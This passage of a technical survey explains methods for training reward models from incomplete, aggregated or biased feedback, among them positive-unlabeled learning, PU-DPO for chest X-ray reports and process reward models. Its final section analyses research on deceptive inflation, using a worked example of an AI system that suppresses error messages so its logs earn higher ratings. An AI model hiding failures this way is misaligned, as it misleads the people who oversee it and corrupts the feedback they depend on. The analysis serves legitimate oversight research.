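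Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on users' true preferences if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. But calculating the true probabilities requires the true p and t, which can't be determined from the copies. Suppose users copy 40% of a certain type of answer. If the networks estimate p = 0.8 and t = 0.5, each uncopied answer gets a soft label of 2/3. The average label is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8, so training leaves the estimate of p at 0.8. If they instead estimate p = 0.5 and t = 0.8, each uncopied answer gets a soft label of 1/6 and the average label is 0.5, so training leaves the estimate of p at 0.5.

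Swapping p and t doesn't even change the likelihood of the copies. Since the two networks have the same inputs and design, nothing in the objective determines which one should learn preferences.

The experiments used three datasets with known ratings: HelpSteer for helpfulness, UltraFeedback for overall quality and PKU-SafeRLHF for the severity of harm. The researchers split the ratings at the median into liked and disliked, and simulated the copies. The naive method treats every uncopied answer as disliked. The table gives R², the share of the variance in the true labels that the reward model's predictions explain:

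| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Non-negative PU risk | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| Best of all the other methods | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM came first on all three datasets, but it led the best alternative by only 0.03 to 0.05. Much of its lead over the naive method also seems to come from something other than its handling of missing copies. Wang and colleagues tested a version that assumed no user likes an answer without copying it. This version counts every uncopied answer as disliked, so its preference loss is the same as the naive method's. Yet it scored 0.244, 0.446 and 0.685, more than halfway from the naive method's score to the full method's on each dataset. Differences in training settings might explain this.

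The simulation may not have tested the method's main purpose either. The researchers set the probability that a user acts to 0.5^(1 − r), where r is the true preference, and then added or removed copies at random to reach a chosen share. If r is 1 for every liked answer, all liked answers were equally likely to be copied, so SCAR held. In any case, the probability depended on how good the answer was, not on whether it was a factual answer or a conversational reply.

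Wang and colleagues argue that propensities varied, because R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell to 0.646 when they froze the propensity network. But a frozen network can also lower R² by getting the average propensity wrong.

They then used the reward models to train two language models with reinforcement learning and had another model, DeepSeek, judge the safety of the responses to harmful requests. The scores are the share of safe responses, in percent:

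| Policy and reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, naive | 83.8 | 90.1 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best alternative | 90.6 | 94.4 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ImplicitRM | 92.6 | 97.1 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, naive | 90.8 | 92.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, best alternative | 95.8 | 95.9 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, ImplicitRM | 98.2 | 98.7 | 89.7 |

Reward models that scored better on held-out labels also produced better policies, at least over the experiment's 20 training steps. The judge counted refusals as safe, so a policy would not have lost points for refusing harmless requests. The reward models learned from the same simulated copies, so the results do not show whether real copies would work as well.

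### Can a team test SCAR?

A team might prefer to keep SCAR and check whether it holds. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, developed a test based on the fact that, under SCAR, ticked answers look like a random sample of all correct ones:

1. Train a classifier to predict ticks and score the unticked answers with it.
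2. Add the highest-scoring unticked answers to the ticked ones until the set contains a share π of all answers, where π is the class prior. Treat this set as the correct answers.
3. Hand out artificial ticks at random within the set, and measure how much the answers that get them differ from the whole set. Repeat this several hundred times.
4. Reject SCAR if the real ticks differ from the whole set more than 95% of the artificial ones do.

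The team has to supply π because any pattern of ticks is compatible with SCAR without it, since c could be the highest tick rate of any type and η(x) could be s(x)/c. Knowing π fixes c at the overall tick rate divided by π. SCAR can then be ruled out only if some type of answer has a tick rate above c. In the example of factual answers and explanations, c would be 42.5% / 65% = 65%, which is above both tick rates. So even with unlimited ticks and the correct π, the team couldn't tell that the real propensities are 90% and 50%. The test can detect violations beyond those that push a tick rate above c only because it assumes that the highest-scoring answers are the correct ones.

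In experiments on seven real datasets, the version of the test that Teisseyre and colleagues recommend kept false alarms within the intended 5%. It was less reliable at finding violations, and on CIFAR-10 images it detected a moderate dependence of the propensity on one feature in 41% of runs and a stronger one in 57%. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for SCAR. Overestimating π often led to too many false alarms, because wrong answers then entered the set of supposedly correct ones.

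Dropping the SCAR assumption as a precaution can also lower accuracy and slow training. When SCAR was true, a method that estimated propensities anyway was 72% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 81% for a simpler method that assumed SCAR. On the other six datasets, the two methods were within two percentage points of each other, but the simpler one trained several times faster.

A team with true labels for a sample can test SCAR more directly by comparing the correct answers that have ticks with those that do not.

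### PU-DPO: learning from reports that leave things out

Radiologists' reports on chest X-rays often omit visible findings. If an intensive care doctor orders a scan to check the position of a tube, the report may not mention a mildly enlarged heart. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, measured how often this happens in CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford. Two radiologists reviewed the images, and a finding counted as present if either thought it probably or definitely was.

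| Finding | Omitted when present | Present when not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

The samples are small, and counting findings that only one radiologist saw probably raises the rates. Even so, a model that learns to imitate such reports will also leave findings out.

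Kobayashi and colleagues correct for this with PU-DPO, which combines the PU risk with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The model being trained first writes a report on an image. Another language model then edits the report into two versions, one that mentions a particular finding and one that does not, changing nothing else. A radiologist checked a sample of 69 pairs and rated 67 as usable.

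The two versions differ in a single finding, so choosing the better one is a yes-or-no classification of whether the image shows that finding. The image is a labelled positive if the original report mentions the finding and unlabelled otherwise. This would not work with two ordinary reports, because one might correctly mention an effusion and miss an enlarged heart, while the other does the reverse. An omission in the original report would then not correspond to one hidden yes-or-no label, and there would be no class prior to use in the correction.

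PU-DPO does not contradict the earlier result that rejections and candidate sets add nothing to a forced choice between two answers. A missing mention leaves the pair unlabeled, so no choice has been made.

In DPO, the model's own probabilities define the reward. Let z be the reward of the version with the finding minus the reward of the version without it. Under Bradley–Terry, σ(z) is the probability that the version with the finding is better, which here is the probability that the finding is present. If π is the share of images with the finding, the corrected loss is the logistic PU risk from the previous section with z as the score:

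R = E_all[log(1 + e^z)] − π E_mentioned[z].

In training, the method also uses the non-negative correction.

Ordinary DPO treats every omitted finding as absent. The corrected loss avoids this error if π is right and SCAR holds. But SCAR is doubtful for a broad finding like effusion, since radiologists may mention a large effusion more often than a small one. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore train on seven narrower findings, such as a small left-sided effusion, each with its own π. SCAR then only has to hold within each narrower finding, much as in Bekker and Davis's separate problems for short and long answers. But even within "mild cardiomegaly", the chance of a mention may depend on why the doctor ordered the scan.

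### Results with random and real omissions

In a controlled experiment, the researchers took images whose reports explicitly stated that a finding was present or absent, in equal numbers, and deleted up to 30% of the positive mentions at random. They compared PU-DPO with ordinary DPO and with Dr-DPO, a variant for noisy preferences that gives less weight to comparisons with a high loss. The table shows sensitivity, the percentage of true cases that the trained model reported:

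| Method | Effusion, none deleted | Effusion, 30% deleted | Cardiomegaly, none deleted | Cardiomegaly, 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 75 | 73 | 77 | 68 |
| Dr-DPO | 76 | 63 | 77 | 69 |
| PU-DPO | 76 | 76 | 80 | 78 |

PU-DPO lost almost nothing, although it correctly left out cardiomegaly in 87% of negative cases, compared with 91% for DPO. Dr-DPO did poorly on effusion, and Kobayashi and colleagues suggest this is because it can discount the omissions only if their loss under the model is already unusually high. Each figure comes from one training run, and ordinary DPO did worse on effusion with 20% of mentions deleted (69%) than with 30%, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance.

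PU-DPO used the correct π of 0.5 in this experiment. With 20% of the effusion mentions deleted, using a π of 0.4 instead reduced its sensitivity from 76% to 69%, the same as ordinary DPO. The formula predicts this result, because reports mentioned effusion for 40% of the images and setting π to 0.4 therefore assumes that they omitted nothing. Using a π of 0.6 instead of 0.5 raised sensitivity to 81% and lowered the share of correct negatives from 95% to 93%.

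For real omissions, the researchers used 500 X-rays that five radiologists had labelled by majority vote. These labels made the direct test of SCAR possible. The researchers compared images of patients whose reports mentioned the finding with images of patients whose reports left it out:

| Finding | Mentioned | Omitted | p-value for SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 46 | 102 | 0.016 |
| Atelectasis | 73 | 80 | 0.979 |
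| Pleural effusion | 80 | 20 | 0.940 |

The test rejected SCAR for cardiomegaly, and PU-DPO recovered no more omitted cardiomegaly cases than ordinary DPO. For atelectasis, where the test found no violation, PU-DPO recovered noticeably more. The correction had worked well for cardiomegaly when the deletions were random, so the lack of improvement is probably not due to the finding itself.

The evidence that the SCAR violation caused the failure is limited. It rests on one finding, and π for real reports is only an estimate. The test also pooled all degrees of cardiomegaly, whereas training assumed SCAR only within the mild cases. The test included only 20 omitted effusions, so it could easily have missed a violation there. Kobayashi and colleagues say the sample is too small to establish consistent improvements on every measure.

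They also tested three models on tens of thousands more reports from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, a similar dataset from a Boston hospital. PU-DPO usually beat ordinary DPO on the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of reported findings that are correct. The largest gain was for atelectasis on MIMIC-CXR, from 0.81 to 0.87 with the model LLaVA-Rad. These tests used only cases where the original report stated whether the finding was present, so they provide little evidence about whether PU-DPO can recover omitted findings.

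### Auditing AI judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better, and have people check only some of its verdicts. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a PU problem. The positives are comparisons people have checked, with the human choice as the winner, and the unlabeled examples are unchecked verdicts, which may be right or wrong.

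Zhang and colleagues represent each comparison by the difference between the winner's and the loser's embeddings, taken from an existing reward model. Their method matches part of the unlabeled pool to the comparisons people have checked, and reverses the judge's verdicts that match poorly. Instead of modelling propensities, they assume that genuine improvements all point in roughly one direction in the embedding space and that the judge's mistakes lie clearly outside it. If people check only one kind of improvement, the method could therefore reverse correct verdicts about another kind.

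With Mistral-7B as the judge, agreement with people rose on all six types of question, by 8 to 26 percentage points. The largest gain was from 37.6% to 63.5%, but reversing every verdict would have achieved most of it, giving 62.4%. With Qwen2.5-7B, agreement rose on four types and fell by less than a point on two. With a third judge, Llemma-7B, agreement fell by 12 points on one type. The researchers chose the checked comparisons by splitting the human-labelled data at random, so the experiments did not test what happens when people choose which verdicts to check.

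## What does a verdict on the whole reveal about its parts?

Evaluators sometimes give one verdict on a group of answers instead of a verdict on each. An auditor may report that 13 of a system's 20 diagnoses were right without identifying which. Similarly, an evaluator may check the final result of a long answer but not the steps that led to it. How much a team can infer about the parts depends on how the parts combine to produce the verdict.

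### Labels from a group's average

Suppose half of all answers are correct, and a team sorts answers into random bags of four. For one bag, the team learns only that three of the four answers are correct. It could label each answer 0.75, but that label is an average over the bag, in which an answer's own correctness has only a quarter of the weight and the other three answers have the rest.

Let k be the size of the bag, a the share of correct answers in it and p the share in the whole population. An answer's own hidden label y is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The other k − 1 answers are random draws, so on average (k − 1)p of them are correct, and the expected number of correct answers in the bag is

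E[ka | y] = y + (k − 1)p.

Subtracting the neighbours' expected contribution leaves ka − (k − 1)p, a label whose average is y. In the example, this label is 4 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

The label is right on average, even though no single answer can be 1.5 correct. A correct answer has zero, one, two or three correct neighbours with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Its label in these cases is −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 respectively, which averages 1. A wrong answer's labels are all one point lower, so they average 0.

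Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, use this label, which we can call w, to build a corrected loss:

w ℓ(right) + (1 − w) ℓ(wrong), where w = ka − (k − 1)p.

The formula works with any loss and any model, and the average of the observed shares is a good estimate of p, but the labels it produces are noisy. When p is one half, their standard deviation is 1 in bags of four and 5 in bags of a hundred. The alternative of marking each answer as correct at random with probability a, then correcting for the randomness, raises these standard deviations to 2 and 50, because the variance grows with k² instead of k.

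According to Busa-Fekete and colleagues, learning from bags of k examples takes roughly k times as many examples as learning from individual labels, so a bag of any size would be worth about one individual label. This result depends on using the average observed share in place of the true p. Every answer in a bag shares the same sampling error, k(a − p), so the error doesn't average out within the bag. Using the average observed share makes these errors add up to zero across bags, which removes most of their effect on the estimated risk.

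The researchers tested bags of 2 to 1,024 images. With linear models, their method did about as well as an older one, mean-map, and unlike mean-map it also works with neural networks. However, accuracy fell when training went on too long. They therefore reported each method's best test accuracy over all rounds, but a team without individual labels could not tell which round was best.

A model can accurately predict the share of correct answers in a bag without being able to judge individual answers. For example, a model that gives every answer a 50% chance of being correct will typically be within about five percentage points of the true share in random bags of a hundred, even though it cannot distinguish between any two answers.

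### How the bags must differ

Random bags are informative because a bag's share of correct answers varies with its contents. If long answers are more often correct, bags that happen to contain more long answers will tend to have higher shares.

Other methods use bags from different sources. Mean-map, which Quadrianto and colleagues introduced in 2008, estimates the average features of correct and wrong answers from the averages of the bags. Suppose 80% of the answers in one bag are correct and their average length is 260 words, while in another bag 40% are correct and the average is 220 words. If c and w are now the average lengths of correct and wrong answers, then

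0.8c + 0.2w = 260 and 0.4c + 0.6w = 220,

so correct answers average 280 words and wrong ones 180. Scott and Zhang's mutual contamination framework of 2020 pairs up bags in a similar way. It treats "from the bag with the higher share" as a noisy version of the label "correct" and corrects for the noise, much as a team can separate ticked from unticked answers.

These methods need bags with different shares of correct answers, because they divide by the difference between those shares. This multiplies any error in the difference between the two average lengths by 2.5 when the shares are 80% and 40%, and by 25 when they are 52% and 48%. The methods also assume that correct answers are similar in both bags, and that wrong answers are too.

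Satisfaction scores show what happens when a team confuses the two situations. Suppose a company wants to train a reward model on user satisfaction, but sees only averages for groups of 20 users. Users in department X are satisfied with 80% of answers and users in department Y with 40%. If the departments are the same size, p is 60%, and the formula for random bags gives

- department X: 20 × 0.8 − 19 × 0.6 = 4.6
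- department Y: 20 × 0.4 − 19 × 0.6 = −3.4.

The labels should average 0.8 and 0.4. A reward model trained on them would give a very large bonus to any topic or phrase typical of department X.

The company can avoid this by forming several random groups within each department and using that department's average as p. If 17 of 20 users in one group from department X are satisfied, each of their answers gets the label 17 − 19 × 0.8 = 1.8, and over many groups the labels average 0.8. The derivation does not require y to be 0 or 1, so the same formula works for average ratings on a five-point scale.

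Mean-map could use the difference between the departments, but it would attribute that difference to the answers. If users in department X are easier to please and also ask questions that need longer answers, mean-map will score longer answers as more satisfying. With only one average per department, no calculation can separate the users' leniency from the quality of the answers.

### Sums and weakest links

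A chain of reasoning is also a bag, with its steps as the members. In an exam, the marks for individual steps may add up to a total, whereas a proof is invalid if any step is invalid. We can therefore infer different things about the steps from an exam total than from a verdict on a proof.

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, found the condition under which a known rule allows a learner to recover the hidden labels. They assume that the members of a bag are drawn independently and that some available classifier makes no errors. The rule must then give a different verdict when all members of a bag are of one kind than when all are of another. A rule that counts the correct steps meets this condition, as does one that checks whether any step is wrong. A rule that checks whether two steps are equally good does not, because it gives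 "yes" both when the two steps are right and when they are wrong.

A rule can pass and still reveal little about the parts. Suppose chains have ten independent steps, each correct half the time. A classifier that calls every step wrong will be right about whether a chain contains an error 1,023 times out of 1,024, although it misjudges half the steps. If the verdict were the number of correct steps, the classifier's failure would be obvious immediately. So when the rule is a sum, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth can bound the error rate on the parts by a multiple of the error rate on the verdicts. For the weakest-link rule with M parts, their general bound is weaker and uses the M-th root of the verdict error rate.

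### When step rewards add up

People can also judge each step directly, as Lightman and colleagues did for mathematics in 2023. Their step labels improved performance by about 8% over labels for the final answer, according to the summary in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Step labels are expensive. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie ask whether totals could replace them in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025). They use least squares to fit a reward for each step, so that the rewards along every recorded chain add up to roughly its known total.

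A model can fit the totals well and still make large errors on individual steps if those errors cancel. Suppose a robot can reach the same position by action A or B and then continue with C or D. If the fitted totals are right for all four combinations, A and B must have the same error, and C and D must have the opposite one. For example, the model might rate A and B three points too high and C and D three points too low. These errors amount to the potential shaping described earlier, which moves reward between steps without changing which combination is best.

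For a policy that takes H steps, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie bound the error in the predicted average reward by a multiple of

H^(3/2) × √(C log(N/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of recorded chains, N is the number of candidate reward functions, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, across all situations and steps, of how often the policy takes a step in a situation to how often the recorded data include it.

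C depends heavily on what counts as the same situation. Suppose there are ten steps with two options each, the recorded policy chose between them with equal probability, and the new policy always takes the first option. If the situation depends only on the number of steps taken, every ratio is 1 / 0.5, so C is 2. If it depends on all previous choices, the final ratio is 1 / 0.5¹⁰, so C is 1,024.

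Language models usually fall into the second case, because everything written so far is part of the situation. Two chains that begin differently never reach the same situation, so the argument about A, B, C and D does not apply. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that their coverage condition then reduces to coverage of whole chains. They suggest that any observed advantage of step labels probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the totals. Their theorem supports this explanation better for robotics than for written reasoning.

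The bound extends to Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole chains, but with an extra factor of V e^(2V), where V is the range of possible totals. This factor is about 7 when V is 1 and about 110,000 when V is 5. Labellers choose a chain with a five-point lead 99.3% of the time, so it is hard to tell from their choices whether its lead is five points or six.

A team that can continue a chain from any step has another way to score it. It can let a model finish the chain many times and record how often the answer is right. Using this success rate as the reward for each step can favour the wrong chain:

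| | Success rate after step 1 | Success rate after step 2 | Sum of the rates | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe method | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| Better method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.35 |

The starting success rate here is 0.65. The better method has a low success rate after one step because the model often continues it badly, and that low rate still reduces the method's total after the second step succeeds. Adding the changes in success rate instead of the rates themselves avoids this, because the intermediate values cancel and leave the final rate minus the starting rate. In reinforcement learning, a step's advantage is its expected gain relative to the model's usual choice. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that rewarding advantages preserves the best policy whichever model finishes the chains, whereas rewarding success rates can fail to preserve it.

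A system that chooses its own attempts must also find informative ones. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that total rewards are enough if the task has low "coverability", meaning that some fixed mixture of situations and actions covers whatever the candidate policies might do. The required number of attempts is proportional to the coverability and to H³, where H is the number of steps per attempt. A similar result holds for comparisons between attempts.

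Without such a condition, totals can be far less informative than step rewards. Chen and colleagues construct tasks with only two steps and a reward that depends on d unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with a reward for each step, but exponentially in d with only the total. They also show that first fitting a reward model and then exploring using its scores can fail forever, because the system may never try the actions that would reveal the model's mistakes. Their algorithm therefore estimates the rewards and the value of future actions together.

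Some feedback gives a single reward for a stretch of steps, called a bag. This is more detailed than one total per chain but less detailed than one reward per step. Tang and colleagues studied this in 2024 as reinforcement learning from bagged reward. *EBaReT* (2025) applies the idea to automated ad bidding, where sales are rare. It divides each bag's reward among its steps in proportion to e^(d/β), where d is a classifier's score for how much the step resembles an expert's behaviour. With β = 1 and scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, a reward of 10 is divided into 4.7, 3.2 and 2.1. Any division that adds up to 10 would fit the reward equally well, so the information about individual steps comes from the expert examples, not from the reward.

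### When one wrong step spoils the chain

Multiple-instance learning is the branch of weakly supervised learning for verdicts of the form "at least one member of this bag is positive". It is used in medicine, where a slide may be labelled "cancer" although only a small region contains any. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to chains of reasoning. In the paper's method, LCA (learnable credit assignment), each member of the bag consists of all the steps up to a given point in the chain, and it is positive if those steps contain an error. LCA doesn't judge steps individually because a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake is hard to call right or wrong.

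The model gives each beginning of a chain a probability of containing an error. Training on the verdict for the whole chain requires pooling these probabilities into one. Under the rule, the maximum is the natural choice, but it failed in an early experiment. The trained model gave probabilities near zero until the last step, where they jumped for chains with wrong answers. It had learned to score final answers, which the maximum allows because the longest beginning is the complete chain, and judging that correctly is enough to predict every verdict.

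LCA uses a softer version of the maximum. If the beginnings have error probabilities p₁ to p_T, the pooled probability is

Σ wₜ pₜ, where wₜ = e^(pₜ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(pⱼ/τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the largest probabilities dominate. For error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the weighted average is 0.54 at τ = 1 and 0.90 at τ = 0.1, compared with a plain average of 0.4. Because every beginning has some weight, training on a chain with a wrong answer tends to raise the error probability of more than one beginning. Sound beginnings also occur in chains with right answers, where training lowers their error probabilities.

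The consistency theorem requires the second effect to outweigh the first. It assumes a finite number M such that no group of sound beginnings appears in wrong chains more than M times as often as in right ones. Under this assumption, if τ is small enough, the expected loss has a unique minimum at the true labels, apart from cases with probability zero. In effect, the model writing the chains must have a reasonable chance of finishing every sound beginning correctly. If it succeeds only 2% of the time from some sound beginning, M is at least 49, so the guarantee is weakest for the hardest questions.

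A small calculation shows why τ matters. Take two-step chains that share a correct first step, and suppose five go wrong at the second step for every one that does not. At τ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model assigns the first step an error probability of 0, which is the correct value. At τ = 1, the loss is lowest at about 0.88, so even with unlimited data the model would rate a correct step as probably wrong.

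The proof requires a temperature τ below 0.5 in every case and below about 0.24 for chains of up to ten steps. The main experiments used τ = 1, so the theorem does not cover them. Jia, Fang and colleagues chose that value because it found errors best on problems where people had marked the first mistake. The method therefore used some step labels, though only to set τ. They describe the choice as a trade-off, since higher temperatures helped on difficult problems and hurt on easy ones.

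The models trained on 445,000 chains of mathematical reasoning, labeled only by whether the final answer was right. They were tested on ProcessBench, a set of about 3,400 chains in which people marked the first error. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of erroneous chains in which a model finds the exact first error and the percentage of sound chains it accepts. With a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, LCA scored 40.2 on average and the best competing method scored 38.1. With a smaller Llama model, the scores were 37.6 and 30.9. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four parts of ProcessBench, the Qwen version of LCA found the first error in only 11% of erroneous chains, and three of the five competing methods found more.

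LCA also helped to choose among 64 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

| Model that wrote the answers | Majority vote | Best competing scorer | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8 | 33.6 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2 | 66.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6 | 70.4 | 71.4 |

One percentage point is five problems, so the lead over the other scorers is small. The large gain over majority voting with Mistral suggests a scorer helps most when the correct answer is rarely the most common one.

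The results were better when the verdicts satisfied the weakest-link rule exactly. Jia, Fang and colleagues took 30,000 chains whose steps people had checked, kept only whether each chain contained any error, and trained a model on that. At τ = 0.2 the average F1 was 64.3, close to the score of a model trained on the step labels. In a similar experiment with questions from 14 fields, including law and health, the F1 was 46.0 without step labels and 49.5 with them. An expert who can tell that a chain contains a mistake, but not where, may therefore provide most of what a step-by-step check would, if that verdict is reliable.

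### Does a right answer mean that the steps were right?

Checking a final answer is easier than checking a whole chain of reasoning for errors, but the two are not equivalent. A wrong answer to a well-posed question shows that the chain contains an error, but a model can also reach a right answer through two mistakes that cancel, a lucky guess, or an error that it later corrects.

Guessing matters most when there are few options. Suppose 40% of chains are sound, and flawed chains reach the right one of four diagnoses a quarter of the time. Then 40% + 0.25 × 60% = 55% of chains end with the right diagnosis, and 27% of those contain an error. If every flawed chain has the same chance of a lucky guess and the team knows that chance, the team can correct for it as for any other known error rate: (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.4. In practice the chance probably varies, since some mistakes have no effect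 on the diagnosis and others make the right one impossible.

Jia, Fang and colleagues simulated the problem by replacing 20% of the sound chains with flawed ones that kept the verdict "correct". The average F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. But these errors were much more random than those of a model that repeatedly reaches right answers by the same faulty shortcut.

Predicting from part of a chain whether the final answer will be right has a different problem, because a chain with an error can score higher than a correct one. *AutoPSV* (2024) proves that the best such prediction is the chance of eventually reaching a right answer. A correct start on a very hard problem might have a 30% chance, while a chain with an error that the model usually notices might have a 60% chance. *AutoPSV* therefore uses relative changes in this chance. A fall from 90% to 60% suggests that the latest step was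 wrong, whereas a steady 30% does not. But a correct step that leads into a difficult calculation can also lower the chance of success.

Many teams estimate this chance by having a model continue the chain several times. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, examined a common rule that accepts a step if any of eight continuations reaches the right answer. If the model recovers from a mistake 20% of the time, the rule accepts the mistaken step 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). If the model completes a correct but difficult start only 5% of the time, the rule rejects that start 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Depending on which of seven models produced the continuations, the labels matched human judgements of the steps 61% to 67% of the time.

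Xie and colleagues first used a language model to find continuations that explicitly corrected the step, and stopped counting them as evidence that the step was correct. With their smaller judge, agreement with people rose to between 67% and 69%. They then trained a scorer, replaced labels with the scorer's own scores where the two differed greatly, and repeated the process. The average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 to 44.3 after the first correction and to 57.4 after the second. Relabelling works only if a large difference usually means the label is wrong. If the scorer has learned a consistent mistake, each round will add that mistake to more labels.

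Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, use neither continuations nor a judge. They copy the verdict on the final answer to every step and let the model hedge. For each step, it divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and a buffer. If the copied label is "right", the loss is

−log(P(right) + b × P(buffer)),

where b is 1 with probability P(buffer) and 0 otherwise. The last step has no buffer, and its loss counts more heavily.

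FreePRM's average F1 was 53.0 with the same Qwen model and the same collection of chains as LCA's 40.2. Jia, Fang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. A Qwen model trained on human step labels scored 56.5. For Omni-MATH, the published results also show how the methods balance finding errors against accepting sound chains:

| Training method | Average F1 | First errors found, Omni-MATH | Sound chains accepted, Omni-MATH |
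|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from continuations, uncorrected | 27.8 | 4% | 91% |
| LCA | 40.2 | 11% | 85% |
| FreePRM | 53.0 | 28% | 73% |
| Noise-aware training | 57.4 | 33% | 62% |

The first three methods used the same chains, while noise-aware training used a different set and extra information from the judge. Part of the improvement comes from reporting errors more often, which also means rejecting more sound chains. Even noise-aware training missed the first error in two thirds of the flawed chains.

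It is not clear why FreePRM works so well. Sun and colleagues argue that training cannot lead the model to put all the probability in the buffer, but a model that did so would have zero loss on every step except the last, so minimizing the loss does not require learning anything about the earlier steps. In tests with a fifth of the data, adding the random buffer raised F1 from 28.5 to 34.3, and strengthening the last step raised it to 49.1. Much of the benefit came from the step whose copied label is most reliable. F1 also varied oddly with the amount of data, falling to 41.7 with two fifths of it before reaching 53.0 with all of it.

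Finding errors more accurately does not always lead to better choices of answers. When Xie and colleagues used their scorer to pick the best of eight answers on four mathematics benchmarks, it was right 75.9% of the time on average, compared with 75.8% for a majority vote. At least one of the eight answers was right for 81.8% of the questions.

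## What if the evaluators are wrong in a systematic way?

Most of the methods so far assume that feedback is incomplete but true, or that its errors follow a known pattern. Evaluators can also make sincere mistakes that always err in the same direction. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball. More feedback from the same camera angle would have reinforced the mistake.

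### Rating what seems to have happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) formalizes this problem. In its model, an evaluator sees only an observation, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and rates the observation by its expected value under that belief.

Suppose an AI system has tried to fix a bug and the log shows no errors. The evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that the bug is fixed and a 10% chance that the system has hidden the errors. If a fix is worth 1 to the evaluator and hidden errors are worth −1, the rating is

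0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

An evaluator who doesn't mind hidden errors, and so values both outcomes at 0.8, would give this log the same rating as one who strongly objects to them.

With many observations, the beliefs form a matrix B, which has a row for each observation and a column for each possible course of events. Then

ratings = B × values,

so B plays the part that the transition matrix played for weak labels. The two sets of values above differ by (0.2, −1.8), and B turns this difference into 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0. Such differences make up the null space of B, and no amount of feedback can reveal them. Comparisons reveal no more than ratings do, since Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators choose between observations by the Bradley–Terry model, with ratings in place of rewards.

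### Two ways in which training goes wrong

Ordinary reward learning ignores B and treats the rating as the value of what really happened. It therefore favours the policy that looks best. Suppose that attempts to fix the bug succeed 60% of the time, and that an openly reported failure is worth 0. The system can either show error messages or suppress them:

| Policy | True average value | Average rating |
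|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.48 |
| Suppresses errors | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training will favor policies that suppress the errors. Lang and colleagues call this **deceptive inflation**. On average, evaluators overrate the learned policy by more than they overrate the truly best policy, and they also rate it higher. The definition concerns the effect on evaluators and doesn't require intent to deceive.

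The other failure is **overjustification**, in which the policy gives up real value so that evaluators underrate it less. Suppose a more suspicious evaluator sees a clean log and thinks there is only a 60% chance that the bug is fixed. The evaluator then rates the result 0.2, even when the fix worked and the result is worth 1. A long log that proves the fix worked takes time to read, which lowers the value to 0.7, but the evaluator can see the success and rates it 0.7. Training will favour the long log, although this evaluator would be better off with the clean one.

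Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. A policy's average rating minus its true average value equals its average overrating minus its average underrating. This difference is larger for the policy that looks best than for the truly best policy, because the policy that looks best has a higher rating and a lower true value. It must therefore have more overrating (deceptive inflation), less underrating (overjustification), or both. In the table, the difference rises from −0.12 to 0.6. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

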